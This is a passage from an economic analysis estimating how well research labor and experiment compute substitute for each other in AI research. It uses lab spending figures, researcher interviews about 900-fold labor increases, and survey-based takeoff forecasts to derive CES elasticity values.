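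Epoch AI also puts the historical improvement in what a dollar of AI chips can do at about 30% a year. Treating price changes as the only cause of OpenAI's growing compute per employee gives the following values of σ:

| | Staff doubles every year | Staff triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per person stays the same | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Pay per person rises 30% a year | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The range includes values that would make research labor and experiment compute strong substitutes and values that would make them clear complements. This spread comes entirely from uncertainty about headcount and pay. The calculation also uses OpenAI's total compute, much of which is used to serve customers.

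Anthropic's accounts narrow some of this down. The company published a prospectus for its stock market listing in the fall of 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* gives its compute and infrastructure spending for 2025 as $7.33 billion, triple the 2024 figure. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that such spending rose by a further 329% in the first nine months of 2026, compared with the same months of 2025, while headcount grew about 170% in a year. For staff costs, Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, gives $1.711 billion in the latest quarter and $489 million a year earlier. Combining these with Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, which reports third-quarter compute spending of about $10 billion, gives a rough comparison:

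| Anthropic, third quarter | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | about $2 billion | about $10 billion | 4.9-fold |
| Personnel | $0.49 billion | $1.71 billion | 3.5-fold |
| Employees at the end of the quarter | about 2,000 | about 5,300 | 2.7-fold |

Compute's share of combined spending on compute and personnel rose from about 81% to 85%, and personnel cost per employee rose about 30%. If Anthropic's compute became 30% cheaper per calculation, as is usual, σ is about 1.6.

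But Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. If that is the right price to use, compute and staff costs rose at the same rate, and without a change in relative prices, no finite σ can explain why Anthropic shifted its budget towards compute. Growth in customer demand is a likelier explanation, because revenue grew about twelvefold over the year. Epoch AI also thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause of the price rise, so it cannot be treated as an outside shock to the price of compute.

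Part of the problem is that the quarterly figures combine spending on research with spending on serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* separates the two, and estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, up from $1.20 billion a year earlier. Hale's figures imply personnel costs of about $3.1 billion for the same six months, which puts compute at 66% of the combined total.

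That is very close to the 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill guessed for leading laboratories, but the agreement is partly luck, because the compute figure includes final training runs and the personnel figure includes salespeople. The personnel figure is also incomplete. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains that Anthropic had booked no expense for its restricted stock units, a form of pay in shares, because they depended on the listing. If the company had listed on June 30, it would have recorded $2.9 billion for them at once. Even if employees had earned all of that in the first half of 2026, which they surely had not, compute's share would still be 50%.

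The method also requires the price of one more unit of compute, but the accounts show only the average price. Anthropic secured $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multiyear ones, according to Asianet Newsable. If an extra chip costs 50% more than the average one, valuing all the research compute at the higher price raises compute's share from 66% to 74%. Anthropic also usually buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, so its compute in any quarter reflects prices and plans from a year or more earlier.

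### When AI systems join the staff

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that coding inference's share of its research compute had risen 100-fold over the previous six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, because it cannot exceed 100%. Coding inference could now be a tenth of research compute, or most of it.

Inference that runs coding systems supplies labor, so counting it as compute overstates compute's share of spending. The 2024 budget was $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. If a tenth of that compute had run coding systems, moving it to the labor side would have lowered compute's share from 59% to 53%. If half of it had, the share would have been 29%. Without this correction, an outsider might conclude that experiments had replaced researchers, when AI systems had taken over some of the researchers' work.

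Anthropic's accounts have the same problem. Its estimated $5.93 billion includes the cost of running Claude internally, and the company says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calibration that research inference was still a small part of spending.

A fall in chip prices can reveal less about how easily labor replaces experiment compute when AI systems supply the labor. In the notation of Whitfill and Wu's model, a copy of an AI researcher needs c/A units of compute. At a price of r per unit, the copy costs r·c/A, so its price relative to experiment compute is c/A, which doesn't depend on the price of chips. Cheaper chips therefore give a laboratory staffed mostly by AI systems no reason to change its mix of labor and experiment compute. Only better algorithms would change the relative price for such a laboratory,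 and they may also change how much compute experiments need.

### Do laboratories minimize costs?

The cost-share method fails if laboratories do not balance their inputs, and one commenter on an early draft of Whitfill and Wu's work suspected they do not. The commenter guessed that Anthropic would get 1.5 times the output from twice as many researchers, but only 1.18 times from twice as many GPUs.

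The base-2 logarithms of these guesses give output elasticities of 0.58 for researchers and 0.24 for compute, which imply that Anthropic should spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The commenter thought the true ratio was about 0.28, roughly a ninth of that. Whitfill replied that the best available data were OpenAI's, which give a ratio of 0.7. That narrows the gap to a factor of 3.5, but moving a dollar from chips to researchers would still add much more to research than it took away.

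No value of σ can close this gap. If compute takes more than half of a cost-minimizing budget, γ is above 0.5, and under the CES formula, doubling labor then never gives a larger gain than doubling compute. Either the guesses or the bills are wrong, or the laboratory has costs that the bills don't include.

The guesses could easily be wrong. With the same total returns, a laboratory that spent 0.7 times as much on researchers as on compute would get 1.27 times the output from doubling its researchers and 1.40 times from doubling its compute. Those figures differ from 1.5 and 1.18, but not by enough for an outsider to rule them out. If budget shares reflect what a company believes its inputs are worth, the gap shows how far the commenter disagrees with Anthropic's managers, who have seen much more of how the company's research goes.

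The result depends at least as much on OpenAI's costs as on the commenter's guesses about output. The next table holds those guesses fixed and shows by what factor OpenAI would be underspending on researchers in 2024 under different accounts of its costs.

| Labor cost | $1 billion of research compute | $2 billion | $4.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries only ($0.7 billion) | 3.5 | 7 | 16 |
| Salaries and estimated stock ($1.75 billion) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 6.3 |

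The $2 billion figure is based on the assumption that OpenAI wrote off its research compute over two years. The gap ranges from almost nothing with the most favorable figures to more than the commenter thought with the least favorable.

Hiring another researcher may also cost far more than one salary. If a laboratory has to raise everyone's pay to attract more people, the cost of the last hire includes all those raises. For this to explain a gap of 3.5, the laboratory would have to raise pay by 10% for every 4% it added to its staff. That is steep, but perhaps not absurd for the few hundred people whom every laboratory wants. The next people it hires may also be less able than the current staff, which has the same effect as a higher wage. Bulk discounts, meanwhile, make extra chips cheaper than the laboratory's average cost per chip.

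Laboratories may also be making mistakes. In a related discussion, another commenter suggested that they underspend on people for historical and cultural reasons. The very large pay packages that Meta offered top researchers in 2025 could be a correction, although Epoch AI notes that Meta also promised its new laboratory industry-leading compute. The original commenter's explanation was that the industry has changed since 2012, so the regression's constant for each firm is not constant in practice. Such changes could bias the panel estimates, but they cannot explain why returns and spending do not match within a single year.

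Some evidence suggests instead that laboratories want more compute than they have. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the company has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" because customer demand exceeds supply. It uses the same pool of chips for research and for serving customers. In the first half of 2026, serving customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar it cost, by Tom's Hardware's figures. The last customers served would have brought in less than that average, but each chip Anthropic keeps for research probably still costs it much more in lost sales than in rent. If its managers knowingly accept that cost, they must think additional research compute is very valuable. That would imply that compute's output elasticity is higher than its share of costs, the opposite of what the commenter guessed.

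### The argument from unequal growth

A commenter on Davidson's note argued against low values of σ using budgets over a longer period. The compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. The research workforce had grown by three or four orders of magnitude, or perhaps two after adjusting for quality and for people getting in each other's way. If the two inputs were poor substitutes, one of them should have become nearly useless by then, but laboratories still compete for both.

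With σ at 0.7, ρ is −0.43. Suppose compute and labor each have an output elasticity of 0.5 today, and compute per researcher was 10,000 times lower in 2012. The share equation then gives compute an output elasticity of 0.98 in 2012, so doubling the number of researchers would have increased research effort by only about 1%. The commenter found that implausible, which seems right given how much the field owes to ideas from that period. If the split was instead equal in 2012, the same calculation gives compute a share of about 2% today, but every account of a real laboratory shows compute taking a large part of the budget.

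Whitfill replied that unequal growth proves little by itself, because compute also became far cheaper, and laboratories would therefore buy more of it per researcher at any σ above zero. That is true of quantities, but the budget argument already accounts for prices. If σ is below 1, compute's share of spending should shrink as compute gets cheaper. The commenter also made this point, and thought the prediction was very false of AI companies.

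Davidson accepted the argument against the simple version of the formula and moved further towards a ρ above −0.2. But he did not think the argument worked if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because these have grown in size along with the models. He guessed that the number of such experiments a laboratory can run had fallen slightly over the decade, since the largest training runs grew faster than the compute for research. He estimated that effective research labor had grown about tenfold. With ten times the labor, the same number of experiments and a ρ of −0.4, compute's output elasticity rises from 50% to 72%. Compute becomes more of a bottleneck, though researchers remain useful, and laboratories have to spend a growing share of their budgets on compute to keep up.

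The long-run argument therefore cannot show which of Whitfill and Wu's two compute inputs is right. It does count strongly against the combined position that σ is 0.7 or lower, total compute is the right input, and nothing else about AI research has changed since 2012. Davidson mentioned ways to defend even that position, such as better tools that let each researcher do the work of many earlier ones, but an adjustment of that kind can make any σ fit.

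The commenter also proposed a thought experiment that does not depend on history, about a company with OpenAI's resources whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. The commenter guessed that this company would progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. It would then be surprising if a company whose staff were all as good as OpenAI's best, and thought ten times faster, progressed much less than ten times faster than OpenAI, since there is no particular reason for returns to stop at the level of today's researchers.

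Davidson considered this the strongest argument against the near-frontier version. He reasoned that the slow company in that version would have more experiments than it could use, yet extra compute would surely still help it, for example by letting it search automatically through many model designs. The CES formula is less extreme than he suggests. With γ at 0.5 and σ at 0.7, a company with a tenth of the research labor does about a quarter of the research, and compute still has an output elasticity of 0.27. A company with ten times the labor does 2.4 times as much research. The loss is larger than the gain, as the commenter objected, but even at σ = 1 a tenfold change in labor changes research effort only 3.2-fold in either direction. Speed alone would produce a tenfold difference only if compute had an output elasticity of zero, which is inconsistent with every laboratory's budget.

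## Interviews about a 900-fold increase in research labor

Budgets show how laboratories value researchers and chips at today's mix of the two, but a software-only intelligence explosion would move laboratories far from that mix. One way to learn about such an extreme is to ask researchers to imagine it, as Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson did in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They published the results in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025).

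The interviewers asked each researcher to imagine replacing each employee at their company with 30 AI copies. Each copy had the same skills as the person it replaced but thought 30 times as fast, so research labor rose 900-fold. The copies ran on extra chips, so the company kept its normal compute for experiments and training, which continued to grow at its recent rate. This setup separates the effect of labor from that of experiment compute.

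Each researcher began with a big project of their own that had taken at least a month. They estimated how long it would have taken in the scenario and said what would have stopped it from going even faster. The interviewers then asked how long the AI field as a whole would take to make 3, 10 or 30 years of normal progress. Lastly, they asked how much each of several ways to get more out of limited compute would help.

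### What the researchers expected

The appendix to the study lists each researcher's estimates. The table converts them into multiples of the normal pace.

| Researcher | Own project | 3 years of progress | 10 years of progress | Other periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 to 2.5 | 3 (30 years) |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | – | – | 3.3 (5 years) |
| 3 | 8 to 11 | – | – | 20 (60 years) |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 | – |
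| 5 | – | 3 | 5 to 10 | – |

The study's summary gives a range of 2 to 20 for the overall pace, but Researcher 1's estimate for the first three years' worth of progress is only 1.5. Researcher 2's 3.3 is the middle estimate whether we use the others' three-year or ten-year answers. Researcher 3 called 8 to 11 conservative for the project, which had taken eight months, and saw some chance that the copies would finish it in two to seven days.

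The researchers also disagreed about whether the acceleration would last. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to take 0.3 years and the first ten years' worth to take three or four. The last seven years' worth would take about three years, which is only a little over twice the normal pace. Researchers 1 and 5 expected progress to speed up further over time. For example, one interviewee thought the easy improvements would run out unless compute grew to match, while another expected a new paradigm, comparable to the discovery of the Transformer, which abundant labor would help explore.

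### The amount of compute and the time runs take

Most of the researchers said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. A two-week training run would still take two weeks, which would feel like 14 months to a copy thinking 30 times as fast as a person. One researcher pointed instead to a backlog of experiments already waiting for chips. Another listed many things the copies could improve, such as model architectures, training data and optimizers, but said testing them all would require compute.

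The backlog comes from a shortage of compute, so more chips would shorten it. Extra chips would also speed up a single experiment, but only as far as its work can be split between them. Some waiting doesn't depend on chips. One interviewee gave the example of robotics, which needs data from the physical world. The CES formula has no term for this kind of waiting, so a researcher who expects a small speedup because of it will appear to believe that labor is a poor substitute for compute. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how far slow processes would limit automated AI research.

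The ways around these limits mostly save compute, for example by choosing experiments better or making them smaller. Stopping unpromising runs early also saves time, as does removing bugs, particularly if "bugs" include experiments that answer the wrong question. Some work barely needs experiment compute, and one researcher thought that fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular use, was limited more by talent than by chips.

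The researchers' estimates of these savings varied widely. Estimates of how much eliminating bugs would speed up the experimental part of a project ranged from 5% to fivefold. For running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible, they ranged from 5% to tenfold. One interviewee thought that competent researchers already choose experiments about as well as anyone could. Others pointed out that large runs lose little time to bugs because researchers test the code on small runs first, and that some techniques work only at large scale. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works on GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

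Some of the estimates are also hard to reconcile with each other. Researcher 5's four savings multiply to a speedup of about 1.4 to 1.5, but he or she expected overall progress to be at least three times as fast. Faster coding and analysis might account for the rest. Researcher 3's savings multiply to at least 400, compared with an overall estimate of 20. Multiplying the savings is too crude, because they surely overlap and some apply only to part of a project. Still, the gap suggests that the researchers did not build their overall estimates from the individual savings.

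### Converting the answers into ρ

Suppose that the pace of progress is proportional to research effort, F. With experiment compute fixed at 1, γ at 0.5 and labor at 900, a stated speedup of S implies the ρ that solves

S = (0.5 + 0.5 · 900^ρ)^(1/ρ)

For the lowest answer, 1.5, the labor term is small enough to ignore, so ρ is ln 0.5 / ln 1.5, or −1.71. For the other answers, ρ has to be found numerically.

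| Stated speedup | Implied ρ | Implied σ | Ceiling with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (lowest) | −1.71 | 0.37 | 1.5 |
| 3.3 (middle) | −0.56 | 0.64 | 3.5 |
| 20 (highest) | −0.07 | 0.93 | about 18,000 |

All three values of σ are below 1. A Cobb-Douglas function, in which σ is 1, would give a speedup of √900, or 30, and no estimate of the overall pace was that high. The middle value is within the range that Oberfield and Raval found for factories, though this is probably a coincidence. The ceilings differ far more than the answers. Researcher 2's answer implies that 900 times the labor already achieves almost everything that labor can, while Researcher 3's leaves room for another 900-fold gain.

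Most of these answers imply a lower ρ than Davidson's range of −0.2 to 0, although he said in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks that talking to AI researchers had informed his views. With 900 times the labor, his range gives a speedup of 10 to 30. Only Researcher 3's estimate, Researcher 4's estimate for the first three years, and the top of Researcher 5's ten-year range are that high. But Davidson was also thinking of AI systems much smarter than today's researchers, while the copies in the interviews were only as capable as the staff they replaced.

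The conversion assumes that one person thinking 30 times as fast does as much as 30 people, but speed may well count for more. Thirty copies might duplicate one another's work, and one interviewee worried that they would spend their time reviewing each other's code. If having 30 times as many researchers multiplies labor by only √30, while speed counts in full, effective labor rises 164-fold rather than 900-fold. If the extra copies add nothing, it rises 30-fold. In either case, the same speedup comes from less labor, so the implied ρ is higher.

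The next table shows these cases, along with two other changes to the calculation.

| Assumption | ρ for a speedup of 1.5 | ρ for 3.3 | ρ for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and number count equally | −1.71 | −0.56 | −0.07 |
| Number counts as its square root | −1.71 | −0.52 | 0.14 |
| Extra copies add nothing | −1.70 | −0.36 | None |
| γ is two-thirds | −1.00 | −0.28 | 0.13 |
| Half of normal progress comes from larger training runs | −1.00 | −0.35 | 0.05 |

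Giving speed more weight hardly changes the ρ implied by the lowest answer, since that answer already implies that additional labor has almost no effect. The ρ implied by the highest answer rises above zero, the threshold above which labor and compute are substitutes. If the extra copies add nothing, no valid ρ can produce a speedup of 20, because even perfect substitutes would give only 15.5.

Raising γ to two-thirds has a similar effect. The last row corrects for the wording of the question, which asked about AI capabilities rather than research alone. Capabilities also improve because companies train larger models. Researcher 2 expected five years of progress in 18 months, but training compute would grow by only 18 months' worth in that time. If larger training runs normally provide half of all progress, algorithms must improve 5.7 times as fast as usual, rather than 3.3 times, to make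 up the difference. The answers don't show whether the researchers reasoned this way.

Even without these adjustments, one answer cannot determine both ρ and γ. Suppose a fraction *w* of a project is waiting that no amount of labor can shorten, and the rest goes 900 times as fast. The project then takes *w* + (1 − *w*)/900 of its original time. The CES formula gives the same result when ρ = −1 and γ = *w*. The three answers would then mean that waiting accounts for about 67%, 30% and 5% of research time, and all three would be consistent with a σ of 0.5. The interviewers could have narrowed down ρ and γ by also asking how much progress would change if the company had more or less compute.

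The long forecasts also depend on how much harder improvements become to find. Researcher 4's estimates imply a ρ of −0.20 over the first three years' worth of progress and between −0.75 and −0.56 over the first ten. The later slowdown could be due to easy ideas running out rather than difficulty in replacing compute with labor. The three-year answers are therefore probably better evidence about ρ, although only three of the five researchers gave them.

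### How reliable the answers are

Five interviewees are far too few to estimate an average opinion. Forethought found them through the interviewers' professional networks and considers their views most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast AI progress over the next decade. Their speedup estimates could therefore be too high, although they also named compute as the main bottleneck.

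The interviewers may also have encouraged optimism. The script had them ask whether abundant labor could get around each bottleneck a researcher mentioned. It also listed several possible savings, but its only corresponding prompt about obstacles was to ask whether there were any more bottlenecks. This list came after the question about overall pace, so it probably did not affect the main estimates much.

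Starting with a real project was a good choice because researchers know roughly how much of their time went into writing code and waiting for results, and they can remember which experiments were a waste. But nobody has worked with 900 times the staff, and extrapolating from one project to a whole company requires guessing how the copies would coordinate. A company could also reorganize its research around abundant labor in ways that a person recalling an old project would not think of. The researchers' reasons are therefore more useful than their numbers. They give some support for σ below 1, but little help in choosing between 0.4 and 0.9.

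The interviews also took place in March 2024, when AI systems could complete short pieces of code but did little research on their own. The interviewees therefore had to imagine both what AI researchers could do and what effect so many of them would have. They would probably answer differently now, though it is hard to guess in which direction. Someone who has seen AI agents write most of a project's code may be more impressed by the gains, or more aware of how much the project still has to wait for experiments to run.

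### Later interviews

Nobody seems to have repeated the 900-fold question. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) came closest in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They cited the Forethought study and asked how AI systems that do AI research would change the pace of progress, but their script did not specify an amount of labor or ask participants to estimate a speedup. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews. Some participants saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by scaling up, while others saw it as a physical barrier to explosive growth.

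Epoch AI earlier interviewed eight researchers about which research tasks AI would automate and when, but not about what would happen afterwards. Researchers have also asked related questions in numerical surveys. For example, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, asked forecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was (METR, 2025).

A new round of interviews could start from researchers' experience working with AI, but even that is hard to quantify. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what Anthropic meant by the fourfold gain it reported from its Mythos Preview model. On one reading, the model was as valuable to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. That would be a fourfold rise in labor, not in progress. With γ at 0.5, it would multiply research effort by only 1.6 if σ is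 0.5 and by 2 if σ is 1.

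## Surveys and stated speedups converted into elasticities

Surveys can reach more people than interviews and can cover smaller changes than a 900-fold rise in research labor. But converting a stated speedup into σ still requires a value of γ. Most of the available numbers come from quick, informal polls, though some are key inputs to forecasts of AI takeoff.

### Older questions about compute and talent

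*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier surveys. In one, in 2019, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked experts about AI progress with unlimited compute, and most predicted an increase of 50% or more. The researchers did not ask a matching question about talent or data.

With labor fixed and compute unlimited, the CES formula approaches (1 − γ)^(1/ρ) if ρ is negative. A ceiling of 1.5 with γ at 0.5 implies a ρ of −1.71 and a σ of 0.37. Because the experts said "50% or more", 0.37 is a lower bound, and values of σ far above 1 fit the answer equally well. Unlimited compute would also allow enormous training runs, so some of the predicted gain may come from those rather than from experiments, which would lower the bound further.

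AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, asked a more balanced question in 2022. Respondents estimated how AI capabilities in 2022 would have differed if researchers, compute, data, funding or better algorithms had been more or less available. Comparing the answers for researchers and compute could give a rough estimate of γ, but a much less informative one of σ. If γ is 0.5, a laboratory with half the research labor would do 67% as much research at σ = 0.5, 71% at σ = 1 and 73% at σ = 2. Few people could judge the history of a whole field precisely enough to distinguish between these values.

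In 2022, Gelles and colleagues surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States. If their current project's budget doubled, 52% said they would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. They also reported rejecting and abandoning projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute.

These answers concern the value of an extra dollar at today's mix, so they are evidence about output elasticities and costs rather than σ. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities. Respondents who already used a lot of compute were more worried about getting enough. If every project had the same production function, projects with more compute per researcher would need extra compute less, whatever σ is. The projects therefore probably differ in γ, and an average across the field is a poor guide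 to the leading laboratories.

### The 0.43 exponent

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. The forecast behind it, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), estimates how fast research would go if every researcher at a company worked 30 times as fast with the same chips.

They avoided asking about this directly. To staff working 30 times as fast, a day feels like a month, but they still get only one day's worth of computing. From their point of view, the company's compute has fallen to a thirtieth. In the notation of the CES formula, with compute listed first,

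F(1, 30) = 30 · F(1/30, 1)

The equation holds whenever doubling both inputs doubles research effort. It turns a question about superhuman speed into one about having less compute, which researchers are much better able to answer.

The polls were small. Six AI safety researchers on Slack gave a median estimate that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because they assumed that research at the leading companies depends more on compute. They then estimated that a thirtieth of the compute would leave 22% of the current speed. Multiplying 22% by 30 gives 6.6, which they rounded to a sevenfold speedup.

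In an online discussion of export controls, a commenter worked backwards from these numbers to a compute exponent of about 0.43. If progress is proportional to K^x · L^(1−x), then 30^(1−x) = 7 and

x = 1 − ln 7 / ln 30 ≈ 0.43

With the same human staff and a fifth of the compute, progress is then about 2.0 times slower (5^0.43). The commenter's own guess for the exponent was 0.5, which gives a factor of 2.2.

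The figure of 0.43 is a compute share, and the calculation behind it assumes that σ is 1. It can't also be evidence that σ is 1. With other values of γ, the same sevenfold speedup implies very different elasticities:

| Compute share (γ) | σ implied by a sevenfold speedup |
|---|---|
| One-third | 0.8 |
| 0.43 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Two-thirds | 2.5 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland call the polls informal and nonscientific. They lowered the Slack median from 60% to 40% to correct for asking the wrong researchers, and this correction affects the result about as much as the answers themselves. Without it, and with a constant exponent, staff working 30 times as fast would speed up research 14-fold.

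The shortcut also somewhat overstates the benefit of speed, because being sped up differs from having less compute. A person with a tenth of the chips can still get a quick answer from a small experiment, while a person thinking ten times as fast has to wait ten times as long, in subjective time, for every experiment that more chips can't shorten.

### Asking about more compute as well as less

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked how much faster research would go with ten times the compute. They did not use the answers to estimate σ, but in principle the answers to the two questions together can determine both σ and γ.

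The Slack group's median was 1.18 times the current speed with ten times the compute and 0.6 times with a tenth. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, the gain and the loss would be mirror images, so a fall to 0.6 would go with a rise to 1.67. The much smaller rise suggests that labor and compute are complements. Solving

(γ · 10^ρ + 1 − γ)^(1/ρ) = 1.18

(γ · 0.1^ρ + 1 − γ)^(1/ρ) = 0.6

gives a γ of 0.12, a ρ of −0.58 and a σ of about 0.63. That is inside Oberfield and Raval's range for American factories.

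The other poll, on Twitter, had 185 responses but asked only about extra compute, at least in the results that Kokotajlo and Lifland report. The median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times the current speed, towards the high end. Combining that median with their guess that a tenth of the compute would give 40% of the current speed yields a σ of 0.67 if the median was 1.5, and 0.84 if it was 2.

These values are all below 1, but they deserve little weight. Only six people answered the two questions, and their estimates for a tenth of the compute ranged from 0.2 to 1. The calculation also needs both answers to come from the same person, but the medians may come from different people.

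Individual researchers' answers probably underestimate σ for a company. A researcher who has run out of experiments to try gains nothing from more chips, but the company can give those chips to someone else. The company can therefore substitute between inputs more easily than its individual projects can, just as the manufacturing sector can substitute more easily than individual factories. Asking about both more and less compute is still a clear improvement, because researchers can plausibly imagine those changes and the method doesn't require a separate guess about γ.

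### Faster, more numerous or better researchers

The estimate for a "superhuman AI researcher" starts with the sevenfold speedup. Such a system matches the best human researcher but works 30 times as fast, and the company runs 30 times as many copies of it as it has researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that the extra copies would multiply progress by another factor of 3, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.

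A threefold gain from having 30 times as many researchers gives an exponent of 0.32 (ln 3 / ln 30) for their number, compared with 0.57 for their speed. Having 30 times as many researchers therefore has about the same effect as making the existing ones seven times as fast. Treating number and speed as equivalent moves the estimate of σ from above 1 to below it. With γ at 0.5, a sevenfold gain from 30 times the speed implies a σ of 1.2. If the 30-fold increase in number is counted the same way as the increase in speed, labor rises 900-fold, progress rises 21-fold and σ is 0.94.

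It also changes the effect of losing chips once AI systems do all the research. A laboratory with a fifth of the compute would then have fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments. The commenter added the two exponents and calculated that progress would be about 3.3 times slower (5^0.75), then rounded this up to 3.5.

Kokotajlo and Lifland next asked eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster a company would progress if all its staff were as good as its best employees instead of its median ones. Their median answer was 6.25 times as fast. About 3.25 of this came from choosing and interpreting experiments better, which the forecasters call research taste.

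The talent answer is hard to fit into a CES formula with a low σ. At σ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5, no increase in labor can raise research effort more than fivefold. If the respondents were right, better researchers must also get more from each experiment.

Kokotajlo and Lifland counted half of the talent gain, or a factor of 2.5, because real companies already employ some of their best people. After a deduction for the copies' lack of diversity, they got a 26-fold speedup. They got a 24-fold speedup from Forethought's interviews by doubling the average answer, to convert it from overall progress to software progress, and multiplying by the same 2.5. The two estimates would agree less closely if the second included the same deduction for lack of diversity, which would have reduced 24 to about 12.

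A third method, which multiplied separate guesses for savings such as smaller experiments and fewer bugs, gave 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected this as too high and settled on 25. Multiplying the interviewees' separate savings estimates also gave a higher figure than asking them directly, about 14 on average compared with about 5.

One of the separate guesses conflicts with a constant exponent of 0.43. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that a company's most valuable team would work only about 1.5 times as fast today if its share of the chips rose from 20% to 100%, because its people would still have to write code. With abundant AI coders, they think the same increase could make the team about five times as fast. Compute's output elasticity would rise from about 0.25 to about 1 as labor became abundant. In a CES formula, more labor raises compute's elasticity only when σ is below 1.

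### The AI Futures Project's newer model

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, replaced its forecast with *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The new model combines experiment compute and coding labor in a CES function, then multiplies the result by research taste. Better research taste can therefore speed up research without being limited by σ, while a shortage of experiments limits the gains from more coding labor.

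The median setting for ρ is −0.155, which corresponds to a σ of 0.87. The model first raises compute to the power 0.65 and coding labor to the power 0.5, to allow for diminishing returns, so in terms of the original quantities σ is between 0.91 and 0.93. This adjustment changes output much more than it changes σ. With equal weights on the two inputs, multiplying coding labor by 30 would raise the output of experiments 4.4-fold without the adjustment and 2.2-fold with it.

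The modelers set these values largely by judgment. They considered questions such as how much research would slow with a tenth of the experiment compute, and how fast it could go with unlimited coding labor. Their 90% interval for the pace with unlimited coding labor is 2 to 201 times normal. With equal weights, that implies a σ between 0.5 and 0.88.

Every value in this range is below 1 because of how the question is framed. A finite speedup from unlimited labor implies a ceiling, which exists only if σ is below 1. The model also restricts ρ to negative values, so it can represent disagreement about how severe the bottleneck is but not the possibility that labor and compute are substitutes.

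*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that only some of its parameters are supported by data and the rest are intuitive guesses. It also doesn't model the possibility that a lab with abundant labor would shift to research that needs less compute. Lifland expects some shift of this kind, and cites it as one of two main reasons for raising his probability of a takeoff in under a year from 26% to 30%.

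### What a 30-fold increase would show

Suppose a survey asked how much faster research would go with 30 times the labor and the same experiment compute. The third column below shows the speedups the CES formula gives if γ is 0.5 and progress is proportional to research effort. The last two columns extend the same curves.

| ρ | σ | 30 times the labor | 900 times | One million times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
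| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 4.1 | 10 | 24 |
| 0 | 1 | 5.5 | 30 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 7.3 | 88 | 42,000 |

Fairly similar answers can fall on opposite sides of σ = 1, as five and six do. Two experts who answered 4.1 and 7.3 would also be on opposite sides, and with a million times the labor, the first expert's curve would give a 24-fold speedup and the second's a 42,000-fold one.

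The dividing line also depends on γ. It is 9.7 when γ is one-third, 5.5 when γ is one-half, and 3.1 when γ is two-thirds. An expert who says "five times" could therefore believe that labor and compute are either complements or substitutes, depending on how much compute matters today. Surveying more experts would reduce the random error in the average answer but would not remove this ambiguity or a bias that most of them share.

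Survey answers given as probabilities are even harder to convert into elasticities. In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold before 2029. This meant that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018.

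The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When asked to suppose that AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the experts gave 20.5% and the superforecasters gave 18%.

Both groups thought that growth in physical compute was unlikely to accelerate much. If that growth supplies half of normal progress, tripling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve five times as fast. With γ at 0.5, this would take about 12 times the research labor at σ = 2 and 25 times at σ = 1. At σ = 0.7, a fivefold speedup is almost exactly the most that adding labor could ever achieve, so the labor required would be enormous.

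A forecaster who was sure that σ is 0.7 should therefore have given a very low probability. But a low probability could also reflect doubts about how quickly companies would deploy such systems, or about how much harder new ideas are becoming to find. METR also found signs that participants interpreted the question differently.

### From staff productivity to progress

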